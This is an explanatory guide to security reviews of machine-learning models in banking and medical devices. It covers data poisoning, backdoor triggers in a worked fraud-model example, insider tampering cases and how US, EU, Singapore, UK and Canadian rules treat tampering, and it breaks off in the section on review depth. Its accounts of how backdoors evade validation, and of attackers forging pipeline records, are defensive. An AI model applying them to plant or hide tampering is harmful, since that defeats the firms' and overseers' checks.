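# Security review of model code and training data before validation in regulated machine-learning deployments

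## What a security review checks that model validation does not

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. To build one that detects card fraud, a bank collects past transactions and labels each one "fraud" or "legitimate". Each transaction is a row of values such as the amount, the time and the merchant's name. Training code compares the model's predictions with the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the errors. When the errors stop shrinking, the code writes the parameters to a file. The bank loads that file into its payment system, where the model scores new, unlabelled transactions.

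The training pipeline is the chain of steps, code and machines that turns raw data into a trained model. An artefact is any file the pipeline uses or produces, such as a dataset, a script, a configuration, a software package or the model file itself. Few firms make all their own artefacts. Contractors often supply the labels, and developers download packages and parts of the model from public sites.

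Before a regulated firm uses such a model, it normally has it independently validated, which means that people who did not build the model assess whether it is sound and works for its intended use. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026 divides this work into three components: a review of conceptual soundness, meaning the design, assumptions and choice of data; outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened; and monitoring once the model is in use. For a new model, much of the evidence on performance comes from a held-out test set, which is labelled data that the developers keep out of training and use to test the model.

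A model can pass all of this after someone has interfered with it. The guidance asks for a critical look at the quality and relevance of data, and it acknowledges that a vendor may not hand over the code or data behind a product. Tampering does not come up. (What the law demands of banks and device makers is a separate matter.)

A security review examines whether anyone tampered, or could have tampered, with a model's data, code, files or training environment. These two questions need different evidence. For example, access records can show that a contractor was able to rewrite labels, but showing that the contractor did so requires evidence from the labels themselves or the model's behaviour.

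A security review also needs different people from model validation. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) recommend building security reviews into a system's life cycle and caution that data science expertise may not translate into security knowledge. *Security for Machine Learning*, an O'Reilly textbook chapter, lists insider manipulation of training data and malicious code in third-party models among the main threats, and states, "Textbook ML model assessment will not detect them."

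### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines poisoning as interference with a model during its training stage. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds, changes or removes training data to alter what the model learns. Some attackers simply want the model to perform badly. A subtler attack plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger might be a small white square in one corner of a photograph, or an odd combination of permitted values in a table of transactions.

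Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, give the definition in symbols. Let F be the model that honest training would have produced and F\* the backdoored one. Let T(x) be the input x with the trigger added, and y the answer the attacker wants. Then a successful backdoor satisfies two conditions:

- F\*(x) ≈ F(x) for ordinary inputs x
- F\*(T(x)) = y for inputs that carry the trigger

The first condition is the difficult one for validators, because it means the attacker also wants the model to do well in validation. Vassilev and colleagues add that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or the model's strange answers would make users suspicious.

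Most early work on backdoors concerned images, but the attack also works on the kind of tabular data that banks use. Tajalli and colleagues planted backdoors in four kinds of model on five tabular datasets and reported success rates of up to 100%. One of the four was XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees. They note that an attacker can poison the data, modify the training pipeline so that it inserts the trigger, or edit the parameters after training. A reviewer who checks only the data leaves the other two routes unchecked.

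Evasion is a different problem from tampering. The fraudster designs a transaction to avoid detection by an unaltered model, so a search for tampering would correctly find nothing.

### Why deliberate errors escape tests that catch accidents

Training data always contains mistakes. Clerks mislabel disputes, and software drops fields. Validation handles such mistakes reasonably well when they are scattered through the data, because they make the model a little worse on everything, and a test on fresh examples detects the damage roughly in proportion to the harm it will do in use. Accidental mistakes can also cluster, say on one type of merchant, and a test may then miss them, but nobody is deliberately sending the model those inputs. An attacker chooses changes that affect inputs the test set hardly contains, so the test score no longer reflects the harm.

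Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two kinds of error by training simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. In one run they gave 5% of the images a random wrong label. In another they stamped a white three-by-three-pixel square on 5% of the images and labelled them all as zero. The random errors cut the accuracy of a logistic regression model from 90.05% to 87.65%. With the backdoor, the model's accuracy was 90.10%, slightly above the clean model's, and it classified 98.6% of the stamped test images as zero.

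The contrast is not always this clear. A random forest, another method built from decision trees, lost only about half a point to the same random errors, so a steady score does not rule out careless labelling either. A backdoor can also lower the score. One model trained on pictures of clothing lost 3.3 points when Khan and Abusaqer inserted a backdoor by poisoning a fifth of the data, though a careful attacker would poison less. Vassilev and colleagues likewise distinguish poisoning that degrades the whole model, which ordinary performance metrics usually expose, from backdoors, which affect only a small set of inputs.

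Inspecting the inputs may not help either. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies an attack called FLIP, which changes only labels. It relabels 1,500 of 50,000 training images, none of which contains the trigger. The trained model then assigns 99.7% of triggered test images from the targeted class to the class the attacker chose.

Clean accuracy fell by about three points in that experiment, from 92.6% to 89.5%. Dey and Islam could measure the drop because they had trained a clean model for comparison. A validator who has only the new model would see 89.5% and have no particular reason to expect more.

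### The fraud model

The example from here on is an invented bank that trains a card-fraud classifier on 2,000,000 transactions. An outside processor labelled 20,000 of them, and someone altered 100 of those so that fraud carrying a trigger, a rare but valid pattern in the transaction record, is labelled "legitimate". The developers also downloaded a text encoder from a public hub, a ready-made model that turns merchant names into numbers the classifier can use. The held-out test set contains 200,000 clean transactions, of which 1,000 (0.5%) are fraud.

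The 100 altered rows make up 0.5% of the processor's batch and 0.005% of the training data, a thousandth of the smallest share that Khan and Abusaqer tried. How much poison an attack needs is a question for the examination of the data, so this section assumes for now that 100 rows are enough. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from insurance, gives some support to this assumption. It argues that altered data from a single branch could suffice, and that an attacker could add it during a later update of the model instead of the first training run. The attacker also doesn't need to know much about the bank. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) assumes an adversary who can reach the training data but doesn't know the model's architecture or parameters.

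### What the test set can show

Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in 1 of every 100,000 transactions, whether or not they are fraudulent. A test set of 200,000 transactions would then contain two with the trigger on average. The probability that it contains none is (1 − 1/100,000)^200,000 ≈ e^−2, or about 13.5%. So roughly one time in seven, the validators would never test the model on a transaction with the trigger.

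Even that figure overstates the test's ability to detect the backdoor. The couple of triggered transactions that turn up are almost certainly legitimate, since 99.5% of all transactions are, and the backdoored model correctly classifies them as legitimate. Only a triggered fraud could expose the backdoor, and the test set contains just 1,000 frauds.

| Part of the test set | Transactions | Expected number with the trigger | Chance of at least one |
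|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200,000 | 2 | 86.5% |
| Legitimate | 199,000 | 1.99 | 86.3% |
| Fraud | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |

In 99 cases out of 100, then, the test contains no example that the backdoor could make the model misclassify. In the remaining case, it contains one triggered fraud. If the model would otherwise catch 900 of the 1,000 frauds, it now catches 899, and the detection rate falls from 90.0% to 89.9%. Nobody would notice that drop, because chance alone moves a rate measured on 1,000 frauds by about one percentage point.

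A bigger test set would not solve this problem. To have a 95% chance of including even one fraud that contains the trigger, the bank would need about 300,000 frauds. At a fraud rate of 0.5%, that means 60 million transactions, thirty times the size of the training set, and a single such case would still look like an ordinary missed fraud.

The calculation assumes that the trigger and fraud are unrelated. This is reasonable for ordinary traffic but stops being true when the model goes live, because the attacker's associates will put the trigger on every purchase they make with a stolen card. The model will approve nearly all of those purchases, even though the validation report gives a detection rate of 90%.

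Researchers address this by also measuring the attack success rate. For example, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds the trigger to malicious test rows, measures the share that the model classifies as benign, and evaluates clean rows separately. This works because the experimenters chose the trigger. The bank's reviewers don't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one, so one more test at the end will not show them whether the model has a trigger. They have to examine the data, code and files that produced the model. The arithmetic also holds only if the test set has not been tampered with, so the bank has to protect it.

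### Tampering by insiders

Tampering cruder than a backdoor can also get past a firm's approval process. The US securities regulator's release *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (SEC, 2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023, a model developer at the investment firm Two Sigma secretly changed at least fourteen models he had helped create. The models were supposed to produce original forecasts, but according to the complaint, after his changes they in effect copied the forecasts of other models at the firm, and certain clients suffered at least $165 million in harm, which Two Sigma repaid. The newsletter Securities Docket reports that prosecutors also allege he tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after approval.

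These are charges, and the developer has his own account. In a 2023 filing quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), he blamed the losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. The SEC partly agrees with him about the controls. Earlier in 2025, it said that Two Sigma had waited four years to address vulnerabilities its own staff had raised, including unrestricted access by numerous employees to a database of model parameters. The firm paid $90 million in penalties. A security review would have reported that access even if no one had misused it, because a review also checks who could have tampered with the parameters.

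In another insider case, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an employee who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). Posts on Chinese social media described a trainee injecting code and altering parameters. Neither case, as reported, involved a backdoor, and the evidence that backdoors work in models like the bank's comes from experiments.

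### The order of work

A review has seven steps. The reviewers settle early which version of the model they are reviewing, because a clean finding about one file doesn't apply if the bank deploys a different one. They test the trained model late, because an unknown trigger is easier to find when earlier steps have turned up something suspicious.

1. Scope: the bank decides how deep the review should go, given what depends on the model and who had access to it.
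2. Fixed version: the reviewers record exactly which data, code and files they are examining, so that a later substitution will show.
3. Data: they trace where the rows and labels came from, including the processor's 20,000, and look for poisoning.
4. Code: they read the training code and check the outside software it needs and the machines it ran on.
5. Files: they examine the model file and any component from outside, such as the text encoder, before anyone loads it.
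6. Trained model: they test the finished classifier for hidden behaviour.
7. Decision: they judge whether the model can go forward, and on what conditions, and pass that judgement to the validators with the evidence behind it.

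## What regulators require before a model is used

In the order of work above, the security review comes first and the validators receive its result. No regulator in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or Canada requires that order. Most ask for some protection against tampering, and most expect a model to pass validation or a similar test before use, but they let firms decide which comes first.

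Some of these texts are binding rules that a regulator can enforce against firms. Others are guidance on what supervisors regard as good practice. For banks, the texts about models are mostly guidance. The binding duties relevant to tampering are mostly in information-security law, which lawmakers wrote with customer records and computer systems in mind. A reviewer who reads only the model texts could easily conclude that banks have no binding duties relevant to tampering.

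### US banks: the model guidance of 2011 and 2026

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. One sentence of the guidance dealt fairly directly with tampering. Banks were to keep a model's code under strict change control, so that only approved people could alter it and an auditable log recorded every change.

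That sentence appeared under "process verification", a part of ongoing monitoring, which starts when a model goes into production. A bank could therefore follow the 2011 guidance and still validate a model whose code nobody had checked for interference. The phrase "implementing the model" clearly covers the program that scores live transactions, but it may not cover the scripts that trained the model.

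At the invented bank, this control would have exposed an unlogged edit to the scoring program, but not the 100 altered labels, which arrived through an approved channel in the processor's own data file. The guidance did call for regular analysis of the "integrity and applicability" of information from vendors. A bank could read "integrity" to include deliberate alteration, though the surrounding text is about data being accurate and suitable.

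The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, called it critical that the IT environment supporting a bank's models have appropriate controls before the bank implements a model. It also said that banks should assess their IT systems, and their controls over sensitive customer information, before developing or implementing a model. Since development precedes validation, this is the closest any of the US banking texts came to a security check before validation. But the weaknesses it listed, such as poorly built interfaces between programs and loose control of privileged accounts, concerned the exposure of customer information more than the corruption of a model.

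On 17 April 2026 the three agencies issued new guidance. The OCC's bulletin announcing it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), rescinded both the 2011 guidance and the handbook. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's own copy of the 2011 guidance.

| Subject | 2011 guidance and 2021 handbook | 2026 guidance |
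|---|---|---|
| Changes to model code | Approved people only, with a log of every change | No provision |
| IT controls | In place before implementation (handbook) | No provision |
| Data | Rigorous assessment of quality and relevance, and regular analysis of the integrity of sources | Critical assessment of quality and relevance, as one possible part of testing |
| Who validates | Generally people with no role in developing or using the model | Rigour counts for more than organisational structure, though challenge needs "sufficient independence" |
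| Repeat review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Use before validation is complete | Permitted with disclosure and compensating controls | Permitted, for example in an urgent business need, with limits or closer monitoring |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to size and complexity | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |

The "Governance and Controls" section of the new text covers roles, the model inventory and documentation, but not change control. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies recommend that banks document their models and track exceptions, which would help a reviewer reconstruct what happened, but they don't recommend protecting the model or its records from alteration.

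The guidance also says that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. According to a footnote, the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. This exception might well cover a bank that let anyone edit the parameters of its main credit model, but probably not one that had sensible access controls and never commissioned a security review.

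Banks can keep the old controls. A bank's internal policy may still contain the 2011 wording on code changes, so a security reviewer should check it before assuming that the control disappeared in April 2026. Leaving change control out of the guidance on models is also defensible up to a point, because it is an ordinary IT discipline and repeating it adds little if other rules already require it. The strength of that defence depends on how much of the model-building process those other rules cover.

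### The information-security rules that still bind US banks

The main federal text is the Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards. Despite their name, they are part of each agency's regulations. An agency can require a bank that falls short to submit a compliance plan, and can then issue an order. Every bank must have a written programme that protects customer information, including against anticipated threats to its security or integrity.

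The Standards list measures that a bank must consider and adopt where they suit its risks. These measures include access controls, separation of duties, monitoring for intrusions, and procedures to keep changes to customer information systems consistent with the security programme. The bank must test its main controls regularly, and people independent of those who run the programme must carry out or review the tests. Its contracts must also require service providers to protect the information they handle.

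Much of the fraud model's training pipeline falls within these rules. Card transactions that identify a customer are customer information, and the Standards define a customer information system broadly enough to include the machines where the bank stores and uses them. The outside processor is a service provider. An examiner could reasonably ask who could rewrite its 20,000 labels and whether a log would show the change.

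Other parts fall wholly or almost wholly outside the Standards. The text encoder from the public hub contains none of the bank's customer information, and neither would a model trained entirely on properly anonymised data. The Standards do not mention models, so they do not require anyone to examine the finished classifier for a backdoor. They do far more to restrict who can tamper with the data than to detect tampering.

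New York goes somewhat further for the banks it licenses. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, protects the integrity of information systems as well as customer data. It requires written procedures for developing in-house applications securely and for assessing the security of outside applications. Training code and a downloaded model component fit those categories reasonably well, although the regulation was not written for them. It does not cover national banks, which the OCC supervises.

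Banks must also tell their regulators of a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The period starts when the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred, so the rule does not help uncover a backdoor that the bank has not noticed.

Recent supervisory changes have added nothing on tampering. In June 2026 the agencies reissued 15 guidance documents, including ones on cybersecurity and operational resilience, but Orrick's *Federal banking regulators reissue 15 guidance documents removing ‘reputation risk’* (2026) says the purpose was to delete references to reputation risk. In August the OCC and FDIC adopted new standards for when examiners may criticise a bank. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* says the aim was to focus examiners on material financial risks rather than process and documentation.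 A missing security review looks like a process failure until it leads to a financial loss, so banks will probably need their own reasons to conduct one.

Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a September proposal to replace the banking agencies' 2023 guidance on suppliers with something less prescriptive. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. Comments were due on 16 November, but on 13 November the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced an extension. The 2023 guidance stays in place until the agencies finish its replacement.

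### Generative and agentic AI at US banks

The April 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies excluded both because they are new and changing quickly. They say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The fraud classifier is neither generative nor agentic, so the guidance applies to it. If the bank let an AI agent read the classifier's alerts and freeze cards, the guidance would not cover the agent.

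The OCC said in the same bulletin that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including these two kinds. No public sign of the request had appeared by early December 2026.

On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, published a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's new name for artificial intelligence, adopted after an executive order. The framework, OCC (2026), has sixteen components, including data governance, cybersecurity, testing and independent challenge. It mentions fraud detection as one use of AI, but according to a footnote, the April principles cover models that are neither generative nor agentic, and the framework is more applicable to those that are.

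The OCC framework's cybersecurity component is more relevant to security review than anything in the April text. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), controls may extend to data and model integrity, secure development, access management and incident response. The law firm notes that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. The framework sensibly bases the level of control a system needs on what would happen if the system failed or someone misused it. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

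Examiners of national banks now have a text that mentions model integrity for generative and agentic AI, but the guidance on conventional models, which banks use for many credit and fraud decisions, does not mention it.

State regulators are also preparing their examiners to inspect AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that attorneys general are pressing Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI outside their guidance.

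### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a directly binding regulation that mentions data poisoning. Its relevant duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for listed sensitive uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that need outside certification.

The Act treats scoring individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk but expressly excepts AI that detects financial fraud, so the hypothetical bank's model is not on the high-risk list. If the bank used the same pipeline to build a model for approving personal loans, the Act's high-risk requirements would apply in full.

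Article 10 deals with data. A provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed under its own name, must manage training, validation and testing data properly. That includes attention to where the data came from and how people labelled, cleaned and combined it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Nothing in the article refers to deliberate alteration. Still, the records it calls for are much the same ones that a security reviewer needs in order to trace a suspicious batch of labels. ("Validation data" in the Act means data for evaluating and tuning a model during development. It has nothing to do with independent validation.)

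Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for certain attacks. The article defines two of them as follows:

- data poisoning is an attempt to manipulate the training data set
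- model poisoning is an attempt to manipulate "pre-trained components used in training"

The second definition fits the text encoder well. It is narrower than the term's everyday use because it does not obviously include editing the finished model's parameters. The general duty to resist alteration would cover such edits by an outsider. It less clearly covers edits by an employee with legitimate access, who is not naturally described as an unauthorised third party. The sentence on poisoning is not limited to third parties, and a cautious provider would apply it to insiders too.

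The words "where appropriate" leave much to judgement. Article 15 does not specify how many rows to inspect, which tests to run or what result is good enough. A provider must be able to justify its choices, but it could justify a fairly light review for a model trained entirely on data it had collected and controlled.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring and most other listed uses, the provider does this itself. It verifies its quality management system, examines the technical documentation and confirms that the development process matches the documents. For a medical device, the assessment is part of the existing certification procedure, which involves an outside body. In both cases, the assessment covers security and accuracy, and the Act does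 not set an order between them. The Act also does not require an independent security review, so a bank could have its developers' colleagues check the security requirements in Article 15 on the same day as the accuracy tests.

A substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment. Providers that fail in their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

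The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements are now due to apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The rules for medical devices may change further, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to cover them mainly through device law instead of applying the Act's high-risk requirements directly.

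Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. At the start of 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had not finished prEN 18282, a draft standard that sets out cybersecurity specifications for AI systems. Once the EU publishes a reference to a finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. Without the standard, each provider has to work out for itself how to meet Article 15 and defend its interpretation.

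The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025, requires banks to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their computer systems in a controlled way. It makes no exception for fraud models. The EU AI Act requires little of this bank, but this general law on IT risk contains roughly the rule on code changes that US agencies dropped from their model guidance.

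### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions in November 2025. Under the proposals, firms would identify where they use AI, keep an inventory and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. They would then use that rating to set controls over the life of the system, including data management, third-party risk, testing, monitoring and change management.

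According to a policy tracker, the guidelines were adopted on 7 October 2026, with duties phased in during 2027 and 2028. The proposals had included a single twelve-month transition period, so at least the timetable changed before adoption. A firm should therefore take its duties from the adopted text and use the proposals only as background.

Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but they carry more weight than the new US guidance because MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. MAS also issues "notices", which, unlike the guidelines, are legally binding. Its notice on cyber hygiene requires banks to secure administrative accounts and apply security patches, among other basic measures. These measures protect the machines on which a model is trained but do not address the model itself.

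The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has mostly described how banks order their checks rather than prescribing an order. In a December 2024 paper on how banks manage AI models, MAS found that most required either independent validation or peer review before deployment, depending on how much was at stake. Its 2025 proposals did not require a separate security review before validation or peer review.

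### Medical devices in the United States

In the US, medical device makers have the firmest security duty. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in effect since March 2023, applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it has processes to provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must also submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities found later and a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the device's software components.

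Makers of software that reads chest X-rays in a hospital network must supply its security documentation before the software goes on sale. The statute does not mention training data, though, and a list of software components need not include datasets, so a maker could supply a complete list without explaining where its X-ray labels came from.

The FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices, last updated in February 2026, recommends submitting a threat model, a risk assessment and the results of security testing. A threat model is a structured account of how someone might attack the device. It should include risks that enter through the supply chain and manufacturing, so a reviewer can use it to cover the company that labelled the images and the site from which developers downloaded a model. The guidance also recommends controls on the integrity of code and data. A maker can meet the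 statute in another way, but it will have to persuade the FDA that it has done so.

In separate draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled device software, the FDA lists data poisoning, evasion and model theft among the threats that makers should consider. It also asks for detailed information on how the maker collected and labelled its data. The draft does not represent the agency's settled position, so a maker should check whether the FDA has issued a final version before citing it in a submission.

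CR515 is a further document from AAMI, an American association that develops standards for medical technology. It is a consensus report (CR), a form of expert advice that AAMI publishes more quickly than a full standard. It has no legal force of its own.

The FDA receives the security documentation and the performance evidence in the same submission, and does not ask the maker to finish one before starting the other. In device law, "validation" usually means showing that the device meets users' needs, and the maker's own staff may do that work.

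The FDA can approve a plan for specified future changes to an AI model, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission. If the changes include retraining, poisoned data could enter years after the original security review. A plan that doesn't cover checks on new training data leaves this risk unaddressed.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) issued supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. The PRA expects these banks to have their models independently validated in proportion to risk. In Canada, Guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers all federally regulated financial institutions and expressly includes AI,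 and OSFI expects firms to be able to trace the data behind a model. The two documents are not legislation, but supervisors use them to judge firms. Neither places a security review before validation. OSFI deals with security mainly in a separate guideline, B-13, on technology and cyber risk, so a Canadian bank has to work out for itself how to combine the two guidelines.

### The regimes compared

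| Regime | What bears on tampering | Binding? | When it applies | Security review before validation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance, 2026 | Nothing specific | No | Since 17 April 2026 | No |
| US Information Security Standards | Integrity of customer information, access and system changes | Yes | Now | No |
| OCC examiner framework | Data and model integrity, as controls a bank may use | No | Since 4 November 2026 | No |
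| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Data poisoning and model poisoning by name | Yes | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products | No, one assessment covers both |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Controlled and recorded changes to systems | Yes | Since 17 January 2025 | No |
| Singapore, MAS guidelines | Data, testing, suppliers and changes, in the 2025 proposals | No, but MAS weighs observance | Phased in during 2027 and 2028 | Not in the 2025 proposals |
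| US device law, section 524B | Security of the device and a list of its software | Yes | Since March 2023, before marketing | No, one submission covers both |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Supply-chain threats, integrity of code and data | No | Current version from February 2026 | No |
| UK SS1/23 | No separate review for tampering | Supervisory expectation | Since 17 May 2024 | No |
| Canada E-23 | Traceable data | Supervisory expectation | From 1 May 2027 | No |

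## Setting the scope and depth of a review

None of these regimes specifies which files a bank should examine or how closely. The bank should decide both before the review starts. Otherwise reviewers tend to begin with what is easiest to obtain, usually the training data and the main code repository, and may never reach the rest.

### Listing the artefacts

The simplest way to build the list is to work backwards from the model file. At the invented bank, a training script wrote that file. The script read a configuration file, a table of inputs and the text encoder, and it ran on a particular machine with particular packages installed. The reviewers trace each of these back to something the bank recorded itself or received from someone else. For each artefact, they write down the owner and everyone who can change it.

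The National Cyber Security Centre's *Machine learning principles*, the current version of its 2022 guidance, recommend that every artefact have an owner responsible for its security, ideally someone who helped to create it. They also recommend tools that record who changed a dataset or model, what they changed and when. An owner can explain what a file is for but is rarely the only person who can change it, and often doesn't know who else has write access. The reviewers should find this out from the permission settings, which include administrators, contractors who have left but still have access, and service accounts, the accounts that programs use to log in to other systems.

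*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. A list with nothing under one of those headings is probably unfinished. The agency also tells firms to identify subcontractors, which is relevant here because the bank's processor may well have passed the labelling to another company.

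Provenance records, which show where data came from and what happened to it, also belong in the scope of the review. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can alter these records to disguise poisoning. Reviewers will rely on the records later, so they need to know who could have edited them.

### Marking the handovers

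The next step is to mark where data or code passes from one party's control to another's. Batzolis and colleagues wrote a rule for language models that also works well here. They start a new stage wherever the people with access, the exposed artefacts or the means of access change enough to raise different security concerns. A project plan might combine collecting and labelling transactions into one "data preparation" step. Under this rule they are separate stages, because the processor's staff can change labels but not the bank's own transaction records.

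The fraud model has at least five handovers:

- the bank sends 20,000 transactions to the processor
- the processor returns them with labels
- developers download the text encoder and software packages
- data engineers give the finished training table to the developers
- developers give the model file to the team that runs the payment system

At each one, the reviewers ask whether the file arrived as the sender sent it, and who could have changed it before it was sent. A digest helps only with the first question. It is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that such checks do not reveal changes made before publication, so the processor's file could match its digest and still contain all 100 altered labels.

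### Who might tamper, and why

Reviewers can describe an attacker's access using the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, in which Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities. Four are control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs the model receives in use. The fifth is the ability to query the model, and the sixth, "label limit", is whether the attacker can set labels as well as supply examples. To exploit a backdoor planted through data, an attacker must control some training data and some later inputs. Anyone with a stolen card can supply the later inputs, so the bank's protection depends mostly on who can affect training.

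The NIST taxonomy leaves conventional attacks on computer systems to other documents, so a scope based on it alone could omit threats such as stolen passwords. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, covers these threats in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Release 2026.07 groups attackers' methods under 16 aims, including stealing credentials and moving from one system to another. It lists model registries, experiment trackers (tools that store the settings and scores of training runs), notebooks and training pipelines as places an intruder may move to. Smith and Ingram argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) that conventional cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers, provided the attacker has access.

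An outside contributor, such as a labeller at the processor, can set the labels on the rows assigned to them. The obvious motive for mislabelling is payment from a fraud gang. The NCSC advises vetting labellers according to the harm that mislabelling could do. Where vetting isn't feasible, it suggests splitting the dataset so that nobody has access to all of it. Cardholders and merchants also contribute data but cannot set labels directly. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors planted without control of the labels typically need more poisoned examples.

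What a supplier can tamper with depends on what it supplies. The encoder's publisher controls its parameters and any code in its files, and a package maintainer controls code that runs on the training machine. Probably neither has heard of this bank, so a backdoor designed for its fraud model is unlikely. A malicious supplier of this kind is more likely to target whatever is on the machines of everyone who installs the component. Smith and Ingram describe a malicious package from late 2022 that shared its name with a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and collected usernames and system files. A supplier that builds components specifically for the bank knows far more about the model, so reviewers should treat it more like an insider.

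An attacker who takes over an account gains its permissions, and the service account that runs training may have wider permissions than any developer. Batzolis and colleagues describe how an attacker who controlled the pipeline's automation could insert a poisoned model, edit the tracking records so that it appeared to pass evaluation, and suppress the alerts. The attacker might want to commit fraud, steal card data or demand a ransom.

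An insider on the development team can usually access the code, the parameters and the training data, and often the test set. They also know which checks the validators run. They might want a share of the proceeds from the fraud, but they might equally want credit for a successful model. They could raise the model's test score without outside help by copying test rows into the training data.

It is hard to say how common these attacks are. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over training, and they list only a few documented cases. The Australian Signals Directorate cites 2025 research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims. Neither source helps much in deciding which attackers to exclude, since a successful backdoor would go uncounted. It is safer to include every attacker with both access and something to gain.

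ATLAS can help reviewers decide what to check first, because it rates techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that users can now filter by this rating and that MITRE now releases updates monthly. Reviewers should therefore record which release they used. Banks including JPMorganChase and Lloyds contributed to the latest phase, although much of its new coverage concerns language models and AI agents, which are less relevant to a fraud classifier.

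### Choosing the depth

Three things should determine how deep the review goes: the model's materiality, its share of outside components and how often the bank retrains it.

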